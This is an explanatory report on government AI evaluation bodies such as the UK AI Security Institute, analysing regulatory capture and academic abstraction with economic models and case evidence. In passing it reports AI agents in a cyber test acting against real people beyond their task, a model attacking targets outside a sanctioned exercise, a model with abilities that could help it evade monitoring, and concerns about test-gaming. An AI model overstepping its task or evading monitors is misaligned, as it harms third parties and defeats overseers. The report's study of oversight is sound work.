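# Regulatory capture and academic abstraction in government AI evaluation bodies

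## What are government AI evaluation bodies, and in what two ways can they fail?

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards and reports what it finds. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and more than a dozen jurisdictions now have something similar. These bodies are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a few private companies make nearly all of them. Most evaluation bodies cannot order these companies to do anything, so their usefulness depends on producing accurate findings and getting someone with power to act on them.

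Such a body can fail in two ways. It can come to serve the companies it tests, which political scientists call regulatory capture. It can also stay independent and produce good research that no decision depends on, which this report calls academic abstraction.

### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, is a good example. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network, direct it to attack, and allow it up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.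 They count the steps it completes and repeat the test several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to solve the network. It finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

It is harder to infer from that score what the model could do in the real world, because The Last Ones has no human defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

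Results like this go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had solved the network in six of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get out of them. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have run that test, because it requires the company's cooperation.

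Other evaluations look at what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. For the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave the model an ordinary cybersecurity exercise before its public release and watched whether it would attack simulated targets outside the exercise. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

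### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of what is now AISI, observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top AI companies, with no common standard of quality and no way for governments or other outsiders to verify the results. The government wanted a tester free of commercial pressure and officials who understood the technology well enough to write sensible policy about it. It gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

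Another argument for government evaluation bodies was their access to secret information. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon, a tester has to know what a weapon-builder needs to know, and governments keep much of that classified. According to the founding document, only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security. Of all the reasons given, this is the hardest for a private laboratory or a university to answer, since either could in principle supply independence and expertise.

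Governments adopted the idea quickly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to a British taskforce of April 2023, which became the UK's institute around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The paper counts seven jurisdictions with such a body by October 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since joined them, according to a 2026 commentary by Marta Granados Hernández for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

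### The main bodies in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of the national testers. According to its home page, it is a directorate of a government department, so it has no separate legal existence and its staff work for ministers. On its "about" page, AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI gets models by agreement. Granados Hernández lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that share frontier models with it before deployment, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in its own posts.

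Testing on this scale also carries risks. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, far outside their task. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most evaluation work by the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

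The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. It has always been housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a change that NIST (2025) set out for its staff and partners. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The wording matches an executive order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

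The center's duties go well beyond testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" within the US government. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and assesses foreign models. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries, an unusual duty for a testing body. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The center had no permanent director then, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

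The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluates general-purpose models much as AISI does, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, which lets it demand access to a model. The evaluation bodies in Singapore and Canada have closer ties to research institutions. Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University. Canada placed its institute under the federal industry department and runs part of the research through the National Research Council.

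| Body | Host | Budget | Legal powers over companies | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year, plus £120m promised in October 2026 | None | Voluntary agreements |
| US CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10m a year | None | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5m to set up | Enforces the AI Act | Can demand it by law |
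| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | About $37m to set up, in 2022 | None | By agreement, or models open to anyone |
| Canada's institute | Federal industry department, with the National Research Council | C$50m | None | By agreement, or models open to anyone |

The last three budgets come from the survey by Araujo and colleagues and were current in 2024. They are not annual figures, so they are not directly comparable to the British and American ones.

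### Testing, making rules and deciding on release

For frontier AI, testing a product, writing the rules for it and deciding whether anyone may sell it are mostly the jobs of different bodies. A government safety institute therefore differs from a medicines agency, which does all three.

An evaluator produces findings, and a legislature or regulator sets the rules companies must follow. In Britain and the United States, the company itself decides whether to put a model on the market. The UK government said at the start that AISI "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. In 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. AISI published its evaluation within a week, but it could not have ordered the company to hold the model back or to release it.

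The EU AI Office can both test a model and enforce the law against its maker. But the AI Act does not require companies to get the office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

Technical standards make testing harder to separate from rule-making. A standard sets out how to do something properly, such as measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives to a person attempting a harmful task. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift. Nobody has to follow such a document, but a legislature can later write it into law, and companies may adopt it earlier because customers or insurers expect it. AISI is also moving into standards and will publish details of new international ones before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A body with no legal powers can therefore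 still shape others' rules, which gives companies a reason to care about its views.

### From access to action

An evaluation protects people only if four things happen in order: the body gets access to a model, it finds something, it reports the finding, and someone acts on it. The last step, uptake, may fall to an engineer at the company, a minister, a regulator or a judge.

CEPA's commentary reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. Granados Hernández, who wrote the commentary, holds a Google policy fellowship, and AISI tests Google's models, so her account is not fully independent. Still, it describes what voluntary access ought to produce, since OpenAI was able to fix the vulnerabilities and had a motive to do so before release.

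The other main route is through ministers. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks at the end of November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read aloud to a parliamentary committee their conclusion that, on the current course and with high uncertainty, AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). He had asked AISI to publish the letter. On the same day he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. This is uptake at the highest level a national body can reach, but it is rather thin so far because neither the committee nor the plan obliges any company to change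 what it does.

Regulatory capture damages the earlier part of the chain. It occurs when an industry steers the public body that oversees it toward the industry's interests and against the public's. Economists and political scientists have written about it for more than half a century, mostly in relation to agencies that issue licenses or set prices. Suppose a government testing team discovers that a simple trick defeats a company's safeguard against questions about nerve agents. The team's director needs early access to the company's next model, has known the company's safety staff for years and trusts them to fix the problem. The finding goes into a confidential annex, and the public summary describes the safeguard as "improving". The company releases the tested model with the fault still in it. No one has offered a bribe or told a lie, but the public knows less than it should because the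 company could withhold its next model from the evaluator.

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes' relationship with industry as productively close and reported critics' worry that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. A close relationship can lead to capture, but it doesn't establish capture by itself. Neither does a verdict that pleases a company, because sometimes the model really is safe enough. Establishing capture requires showing that the body would have tested or said something different if it had needed nothing from the company, and outsiders can seldom observe that directly.

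Academic abstraction causes failure at a later stage, between the report and the action. The term here means a drift toward research that may be sound but does not bear on any decision the body exists to inform. Suppose an institute spends eighteen months on a new statistical measure of how persuasive models are across forty languages. The work is careful, a good journal publishes it, and other researchers cite it. During those months, a health minister has to decide whether hospitals may use a particular model to advise patients. The paper covers none of the models the hospitals are considering and gives no threshold at which persuasiveness becomes a concern. The minister therefore decides without it, even though nobody has suppressed or distorted anything.

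An evaluation body is not too abstract merely because a minister ignores its warnings or because its research is far from today's decisions. If the institute had sent the minister a clear, timely warning about the hospital model and the minister had ignored it, the institute's work would still not have affected the decision, but the fault would lie with the minister. When AISI began tracking cyber abilities in 2023, testers would have learned almost nothing from trying models on a 32-step attack on a company network, because even a year later the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Three years on, the government's warning about Mythos Preview came from a test of that kind.

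## Can a body that makes no rules be captured?

An evaluation body without legal powers cannot ban a model, fine a company or set a price. Under the best-known economic theory of capture, this makes it a poor target. Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries demand regulation and the political process supplies it. The state matters to an industry, he wrote, because of its "power to prohibit or compel, to take or give money" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). An established trucking firm, for example, benefits when the state refuses permits to new competitors.

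Stigler also argued that industries tend to get their way because a few firms with a great deal at stake organise more readily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A ProMarket essay written fifty years later puts overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses and gives that sentence as the prime example. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify the article with the idea that regulation serves private interests.

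If this were the whole theory, AI companies would lobby legislatures and leave the testers alone.

### An agency that can only inform

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, described a kind of capture that requires no rule-making power. In their model, Congress sets a monopoly firm's price and payment, while an agency only investigates and reports.

In Laffont and Tirole's working paper (1988), the firm is either efficient or inefficient, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress would pay the firm less if it knew the firm was efficient, so an efficient firm makes extra profit as long as Congress doesn't know. Congress lacks the time and expertise to find out for itself, so it relies on the agency. The agency sometimes discovers the truth and sometimes learns nothing. It cannot fake a discovery, because a discovery comes with proof. But it can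 hide one by claiming that it found nothing, and Congress cannot tell whether that claim is true.

An efficient firm will reward the agency for that pretence, though rarely with cash. Laffont and Tirole mention the hope of a later job, personal friendships and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. To give the agency a favour worth $1, the firm has to spend more than $1, written as 1 + λ in their model. If keeping Congress ignorant is worth Φ to the firm, the agency can gain at most Φ / (1 + λ) by keeping quiet. Congress will get honest reports if it pays the agency at least that much more for a finding than for an empty report.

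In the model, Congress does this and no bribe ever changes hands. The threat of collusion still costs the public, because Congress has to pay the agency extra and give the firm a contract with weaker incentives to cut costs. Congress weakens the incentives to reduce the profit the firm can make from Congress's ignorance. Laffont and Tirole therefore regard visible collusion as a small part of collusion's effect, and the rules that exist to prevent it as the larger part.

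The model also predicts that the groups trying to influence such an agency will be those that gain from Congress's ignorance, and not only companies. Consumers of the firm's product want Congress to know the truth, but the agency's pay already gives it a reason to tell Congress, so consumers have no reason to influence it. In one version, residents who suffer from the firm's pollution gain when the agency hides what it knows, because an uninformed Congress orders less output. Their pressure therefore adds to the firm's.

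An evaluator that makes no rules can still withhold findings in return for some benefit, as long as someone else makes decisions that depend on its reports.

### When silence pays: an illustrative calculation

The condition comes down to comparing two quantities. Let S be what silence is worth to the company, k the share of that value that reaches the evaluator, and R what the evaluator gains by reporting. Silence pays the evaluator when

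kS > R

In Laffont and Tirole's notation, S is Φ, k is 1 / (1 + λ), and R is the extra reward for a finding.

In the earlier example, testers find a simple trick that defeats a company's safeguards. The company would have to delay its launch to fix the fault, and the delay would cost £10 million. If the evaluator stays silent, it gains the equivalent of 5% of that sum, or £500,000, through early access to the next model, job prospects for its staff and a good name in the industry. Reporting the fault is worth £300,000 to it in credit with ministers and professional reputation, so it gains more by staying silent. The table shows what happens when the circumstances change. All the figures are invented for illustration.

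| Case | S | k | kS | R | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £10m | 5% | £500,000 | £300,000 | Silence |
| The law guarantees access, and staff may not join the company for two years | £10m | 2% | £200,000 | £300,000 | Reporting |
| An outside reviewer checks unpublished findings | £10m | 5% | £500,000 | £600,000 | Reporting |
| The company gets time to fix the fault before publication | £4m | 5% | £200,000 | £300,000 | Reporting |
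| Guaranteed access and the job ban, but a far more valuable launch | £1bn | 2% | £20m | £300,000 | Silence |

Guaranteed access and a job ban lower k because the company can no longer withhold access or offer jobs. The outside reviewer raises R. The table is based on a one-in-four chance that the reviewer discovers a concealed finding, which would cost the evaluator £1.2 million in funding and reputation. This adds £300,000 to the incentive to report. Allowing time to fix the fault lowers S, much as Congress does in the model by reducing the profit from ignorance.

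Paying testers a bonus for each finding would also raise R, but it would give them a motive to exaggerate. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model cannot exaggerate because it needs proof. An AI tester who decides which answers count as dangerous can do so more easily.

In the last row, where £1 billion is at stake, k would have to fall below 0.03 percent before reporting a finding paid more than hiding it. Safeguards adequate for a modest product can fail for a very valuable one unless the penalty for hiding a finding grows with the finding's importance.

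A company can also raise k without making anyone an offer. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that when a firm publicly hires a regulator who went easy on it, later regulators learn that leniency is rewarded. They cannot learn this from bribes, which both sides have to hide, whereas the firm can defend the hire by pointing to the person's skills. This is one reason the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it oversees, can matter even when no individual move involves a bargain.

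These quantities are all hard to measure, and the gains do not all go to the same people. A director may care most about access to the next model, while a junior tester may care more about getting their next job. A rule that removes one person's motive for staying silent can therefore fail to remove the other's.

### Capture without a bargain

The calculation starts when an evaluator already has a finding and is deciding whether to disclose it, but influence can work earlier. Laffont and Tirole treat the agency's chance of discovering the truth as fixed, in effect by its budget, but real testers decide how hard to look. They can therefore test a model less thoroughly and avoid making a finding they would have to hide.

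Regulators may favor an industry without noticing it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2013) examines cultural capture, which works through shared background, status and outlook, in American financial regulation. According to ProMarket, Kwak argued that in the years before the crisis the financial sector won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Regulators listen more readily to people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual standing, and people they have social relationships with.

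This could happen in an AI evaluation body. A tester gets an alarming result and shows it to the company's safety team, whom she considers able and well-meaning colleagues. They tell her it is a quirk of the test. She would have pressed a stranger for evidence, but she accepts their explanation and drops the finding. Nobody has offered her anything, so k is zero, and a ban on later employment would not have changed the outcome.

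The problem with cultural capture as an explanation is that it could fit almost any decision an industry likes. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that cultural capture is difficult to prove, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them and data on regulators' social lives are scarce. A simpler possibility in the tester's case is that the company's explanation was correct.

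### What an accusation of capture has to show

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book that includes Kwak's chapter, set a demanding standard. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to say what the public interest was, and show that policy shifted away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry acted to cause the shift.

The public interest in an evaluation body's work is fairly easy to define. It is accurate findings about serious risks, early enough to be used. A shift away from that interest might show up as a difference between the draft and final versions of a report, or as a test the body planned and then dropped. Evidence of industry action might be an email in which a company asks for the change.

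Even an email like that could be innocent, since companies correct real mistakes and have good reason to ask testers to leave out details that would help an attacker. The accuser would have to show that the body gave in to the company on something it should have told the public or the government. This standard protects honest evaluators from poorly supported accusations, but it also makes a captured evaluator very hard to expose, because drafts and correspondence are usually confidential.

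### What researchers have found in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists general reasons to expect capture in AI: innovation is rapid, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Direct evidence is more limited, and the two most relevant studies cover AI policy as a whole, with little about government testers.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad policies that industry did not influence and successful lobbying for good ones. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly Americans from think tanks, advocacy groups, universities and Congress. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose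 models. Wei showed them a table of ways industry can exert influence and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power and collaboration | 10 |
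| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and the like | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official processes | 1 |

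Agenda-setting and information management are forms of information capture, which works through dependence on the industry for facts, data or expertise. Interviewees said that companies hold workshops for officials on which AI harms matter most, that companies' own safety policies become the starting point for regulation, and that companies choose the metrics for harm, which may be poor substitutes for the harm itself. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than anyone in government.

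Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government as a remedy for capture. An evaluation body provides that expertise, so it can reduce the government's dependence on companies for facts. It also gives companies a new body to influence, because officials may trust its figures more than the industry's.

The interviews are mixed on cultural capture. Seven interviewees mentioned the influence of status, but nobody suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. One policy analyst saw some indirect influence on private AI auditors, who speak at the same events as the companies they assess.

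These counts show what well-placed people thought important after seeing a list, not how often each thing happens or whether it works. Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against calling it captured while the debate over regulation continues. Most feared regulation that is too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed the danger associated with Stigler, that established firms will use rules to keep out competitors. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm had broad support. That makes it difficult to agree on the public interest that a captured policy is supposed to depart from.

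*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a much harsher view. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between late 2023 and early 2025. The other 25 were a random sample from the researchers' own collection of articles about regulation and capture.

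They counted 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or strained interpretations of existing law. Sixteen articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 contained the complaint that it is red tape. They also found ten high-profile revolving-door cases, six in the United States and three in Britain. They conclude that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency.

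The method does not support such a strong conclusion. Two people read each article independently and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. For 35, they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped the labels they could not agree on. That is a reasonable procedure, but so much initial disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. The results also depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection and 3 percent of the Reuters articles.

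The categories are also very broad. A company that ignores copyright law counts as capture, although it may not have influenced any public body. So does a government that repeats an industry argument, even if its ministers sincerely believe it. Birhane and colleagues provide a wide catalogue of tactics, with published articles that others can check, but they acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulatory outcome.

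Interviews are better for learning about dinners and private meetings that newspapers never report, though they depend on what the experts noticed and were willing to say. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the two studies give good evidence that AI companies try to influence policy, but much weaker evidence that policy changed as a result. Neither method is likely to detect a testing team's decision to leave a result out of a report.

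### Does leaving the rules to others protect an evaluator?

Lacking the power to regulate might protect an institute from capture. Araujo and colleagues proposed in their 2024 study that safety institutes respond to fears of capture by being transparent and by keeping to research, standards and cooperation, while other agencies regulate. An institute that does not regulate companies can work with them more easily and can still advise the agencies that do. They also thought that being part of government may have made the institutes less open to capture than an industry-led body would be.

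An evaluator that cannot block a launch is a less valuable target for capture than one whose bad test results block it automatically, because the company has less reason to want those results hidden. How much less depends on what other people do with the findings. Suppose a finding would cost the company £10 million if a regulator acted on it, and there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator would. Keeping the finding quiet is then worth £2 million to the company. If a new law obliges the regulator to act on every such finding, keeping it quiet is worth the full £10 million, even though the evaluator has gained no powers. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model is in much the same position, since Congress makes every decision and relies on the agency for the facts.

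Having no powers can also raise k. Unlike a regulator with a legal right to inspect models, an evaluator with voluntary access needs a company's goodwill to see its next model.

Whoever supplies the facts also has some influence over the rules, since a legislature can write an evaluator's measure of uplift into law. If companies have shaped that measure, perhaps with data that only they have, they have influenced the law without lobbying legislators. One of Wei's interviewees pointed to the many industry comments on an earlier AI risk framework from NIST. Inviting comments is a sensible way to find mistakes in a draft, but companies can afford to write more comments than anyone else.

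Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that voluntary cooperation between companies and an institute may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. Ministers can point to the testing as a sign that the problem is being dealt with. The industry would benefit from this even if every finding were accurate and public, so better incentives for the evaluator would not prevent it.

Leaving the rules to another agency best protects an evaluator from capture when that agency can get its facts elsewhere. If a university or another country's institute is likely to find the same fault, a company gains little from one evaluator's silence. Outside groups can run many tests of ordinary public models, but they usually cannot run tests that depend on classified knowledge or on a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Those are the tests for which governments most wanted their own evaluators.

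## What does dependence on companies for models, staff and money do to an evaluator?

AISI needs a company's help to switch off a model's safeguards, so its most useful tests depend on the company's goodwill. AI companies also want to hire the people who can run those tests, usually for more than a government will pay. They put money into research that AISI organises, and they sign agreements with ministers that cover investment as well as safety. In the earlier calculation, access and jobs let a company raise k, the share of the value of silence that reaches the evaluator. Investment affects R instead, because it can make ministers less grateful for bad news.

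### Models: promises and delivery

Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give the British AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to their latest models before release. AISI reported the following February that it had begun pre-deployment testing. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, cites press reports that three of the four companies had failed to provide the access AISI had asked for by May. The commitment was not legally binding, so AISI could not enforce it.

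Access then improved. In late 2024 AISI published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both conducted with its American counterpart. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's running list of publications, also includes alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. This counts against the fear that companies would let the promise lapse once the summit's publicity faded.

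An evaluator that depends on companies for models cannot count on access to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI lost early access for 17 days that autumn, after the White House asked American companies to hold new models back. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get early access, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

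### How deep the access goes

The full terms of AISI's agreements with companies are not public. The best guide is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, which lists what the institute wants from companies. AISI asks for the version of the model that the company intends to release and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. It also wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task), and to have regular discussions with the company's own testers, including about their results.

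AISI asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, and that model would score well without being any safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed this among the ways to game an evaluation.

In 2024, testers usually got much less than the access on AISI's list. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that they could generally only send prompts through an API, the interface programmers use to work with a model, and could not see the training data. By 2026 AISI was getting a good part of what it had asked for, at least from OpenAI. It tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

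The remaining gaps can still matter. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, AISI noted that the ordinary user interface often did not provide summaries of the model's reasoning. Up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its own cyber tests, so the gap also affected its safety precautions.

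Companies may also give evaluators a different version of a model from the one they release to the public, which the Ada Lovelace Institute warned could be a "bait-and-switch". Even small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. The versions can differ without any deceit, because developers keep adjusting a model until launch. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final one and are available earlier. That would give it more time, but the results would be less certain to apply to the product. AISI said that how to define "sufficiently similar" was still an open scientific question.

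### How much time testers get

AISI's 2024 plan has three tiers of testing, and a worrying result in one triggers the next. The first tier is automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff spend checking and writing up the results. The middle tier adds manual work, such as inventing new ways around the safeguards, and the tests themselves take one to two weeks. The deepest tier can take several weeks. Specialists attack the model at length, and AISI may run experiments on how much it helps human volunteers.

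A company that delivers its model ten days before launch rules out the most thorough tests, even though it hasn't refused anything. This can happen without any intent to limit testing, because companies are racing to release models and each week of outside testing is another week in which a competitor may release first.

AISI saves time by preparing its experiments before the model arrives, along with a draft report containing the kind of headline statements it expects to make. It adopted this practice mainly for quality control. The practice should also make it harder to soften a report quietly, because anyone doing so has to depart from a draft that colleagues have already approved.

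Evaluators still ran short of time with GPT-6 Astra. AISI, which was studying whether people could reliably monitor the model, could not complete the tests in which Astra worked as an agent. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it would succeed. Apollo Research, a private evaluator based in London, had three days with the model and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the model often remarked that it was being tested. OpenAI published both evaluators' caveats in the system card, so readers could see how limited the testing was, but it released the model anyway.

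### Who sees the findings first

AISI gives its results to the company before release, since the company needs them to fix any problems. *Early lessons* describes no right for companies to approve or edit AISI's public reports, and no duty for AISI to publish.

OpenAI published the first public account of AISI's alignment findings on GPT-6 Astra in the model's system card on 3 September 2026. AISI published its own account of the most troubling result on 28 September. For the three and a half weeks in between, the public knew AISI's work on the model mainly through a document published by the company it had tested.

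Security rules further limit how many people know what a test found. AISI divides its staff into groups, each with access only to what it needs, and uses code names for companies and individual tests. Companies would be foolish to share an unreleased model without such precautions, but they also mean that few people inside AISI would notice if a finding were left out of a report.

### Which risks get tested

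Companies can also influence which tests are run. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluation, from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society groups, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Many evaluators told the institute that current practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators. Commercial incentives lead large companies to prioritize performance and safety problems that could hurt their reputation, even where other problems might do society more harm.

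That complaint was about the whole field. AISI said in 2024 that it chose its own subjects based on their potential for harm and where government expertise adds most. The subjects were misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on society, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards. OpenAI's system card also emphasizes biological, chemical and cyber risks. The overlap could mean that companies have shaped AISI's idea of what is dangerous, or that both drew sensible conclusions from the same evidence. If AISI had dropped a subject that companies disliked, that would be stronger evidence of capture.

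### The case for voluntary access

AISI calls itself "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". That phrase will worry anyone who fears capture, but a partner may see a company's internal test results and talk to the engineers who built the safeguards. Companies also have reasons to want such a partner, one of which is that AISI can draw on classified knowledge they lack. In CEPA's commentary, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described third-party testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

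A company that withheld its next model to punish AISI for a harsh report would lose AISI's help, which weakens the threat. The dependence is still unequal, because AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased OpenAI model, which OpenAI can test by itself. AISI also has an institutional interest in keeping its access, apart from any concern for safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's operating model revolves around getting models early, and that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits.

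### Staff: where testers come from and where they go

The British institute recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months. According to CEPA's commentary, hiring from DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped it win companies' trust. This is probably true, but such hiring could also lead to cultural capture, because a former colleague may get franker answers from a company's safety team but also be slower to doubt them.

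Hiring testers who have never worked on frontier models also has drawbacks. They would have to rely more on companies to explain what they were seeing, which would make information capture more likely. The MPs' committee wants the government to "constantly refresh" its skills at the frontier, and most of those skills are currently in industry.

Movement in the other direction is harder to assess, because the public evidence consists mainly of individual careers. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, was founding an AI startup in San Francisco when he spoke to CEPA. His move shows only that people with these skills can leave for the private sector. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has attracted talented staff despite paying less than the private sector; many of these staff presumably care about the work itself.

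Companies can still offer evaluators much higher pay. Suppose a tester earns £100,000 and a frontier company would pay her £300,000. Over three years she would earn an extra £600,000 before tax, far more than a public body could pay her for being candid. Whether this corrupts her work depends on whether the company prefers to hire people who went easy on it or people who were good at finding its faults. Economists have tested both possibilities in other fields.

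### What happens to people's work before they change sides

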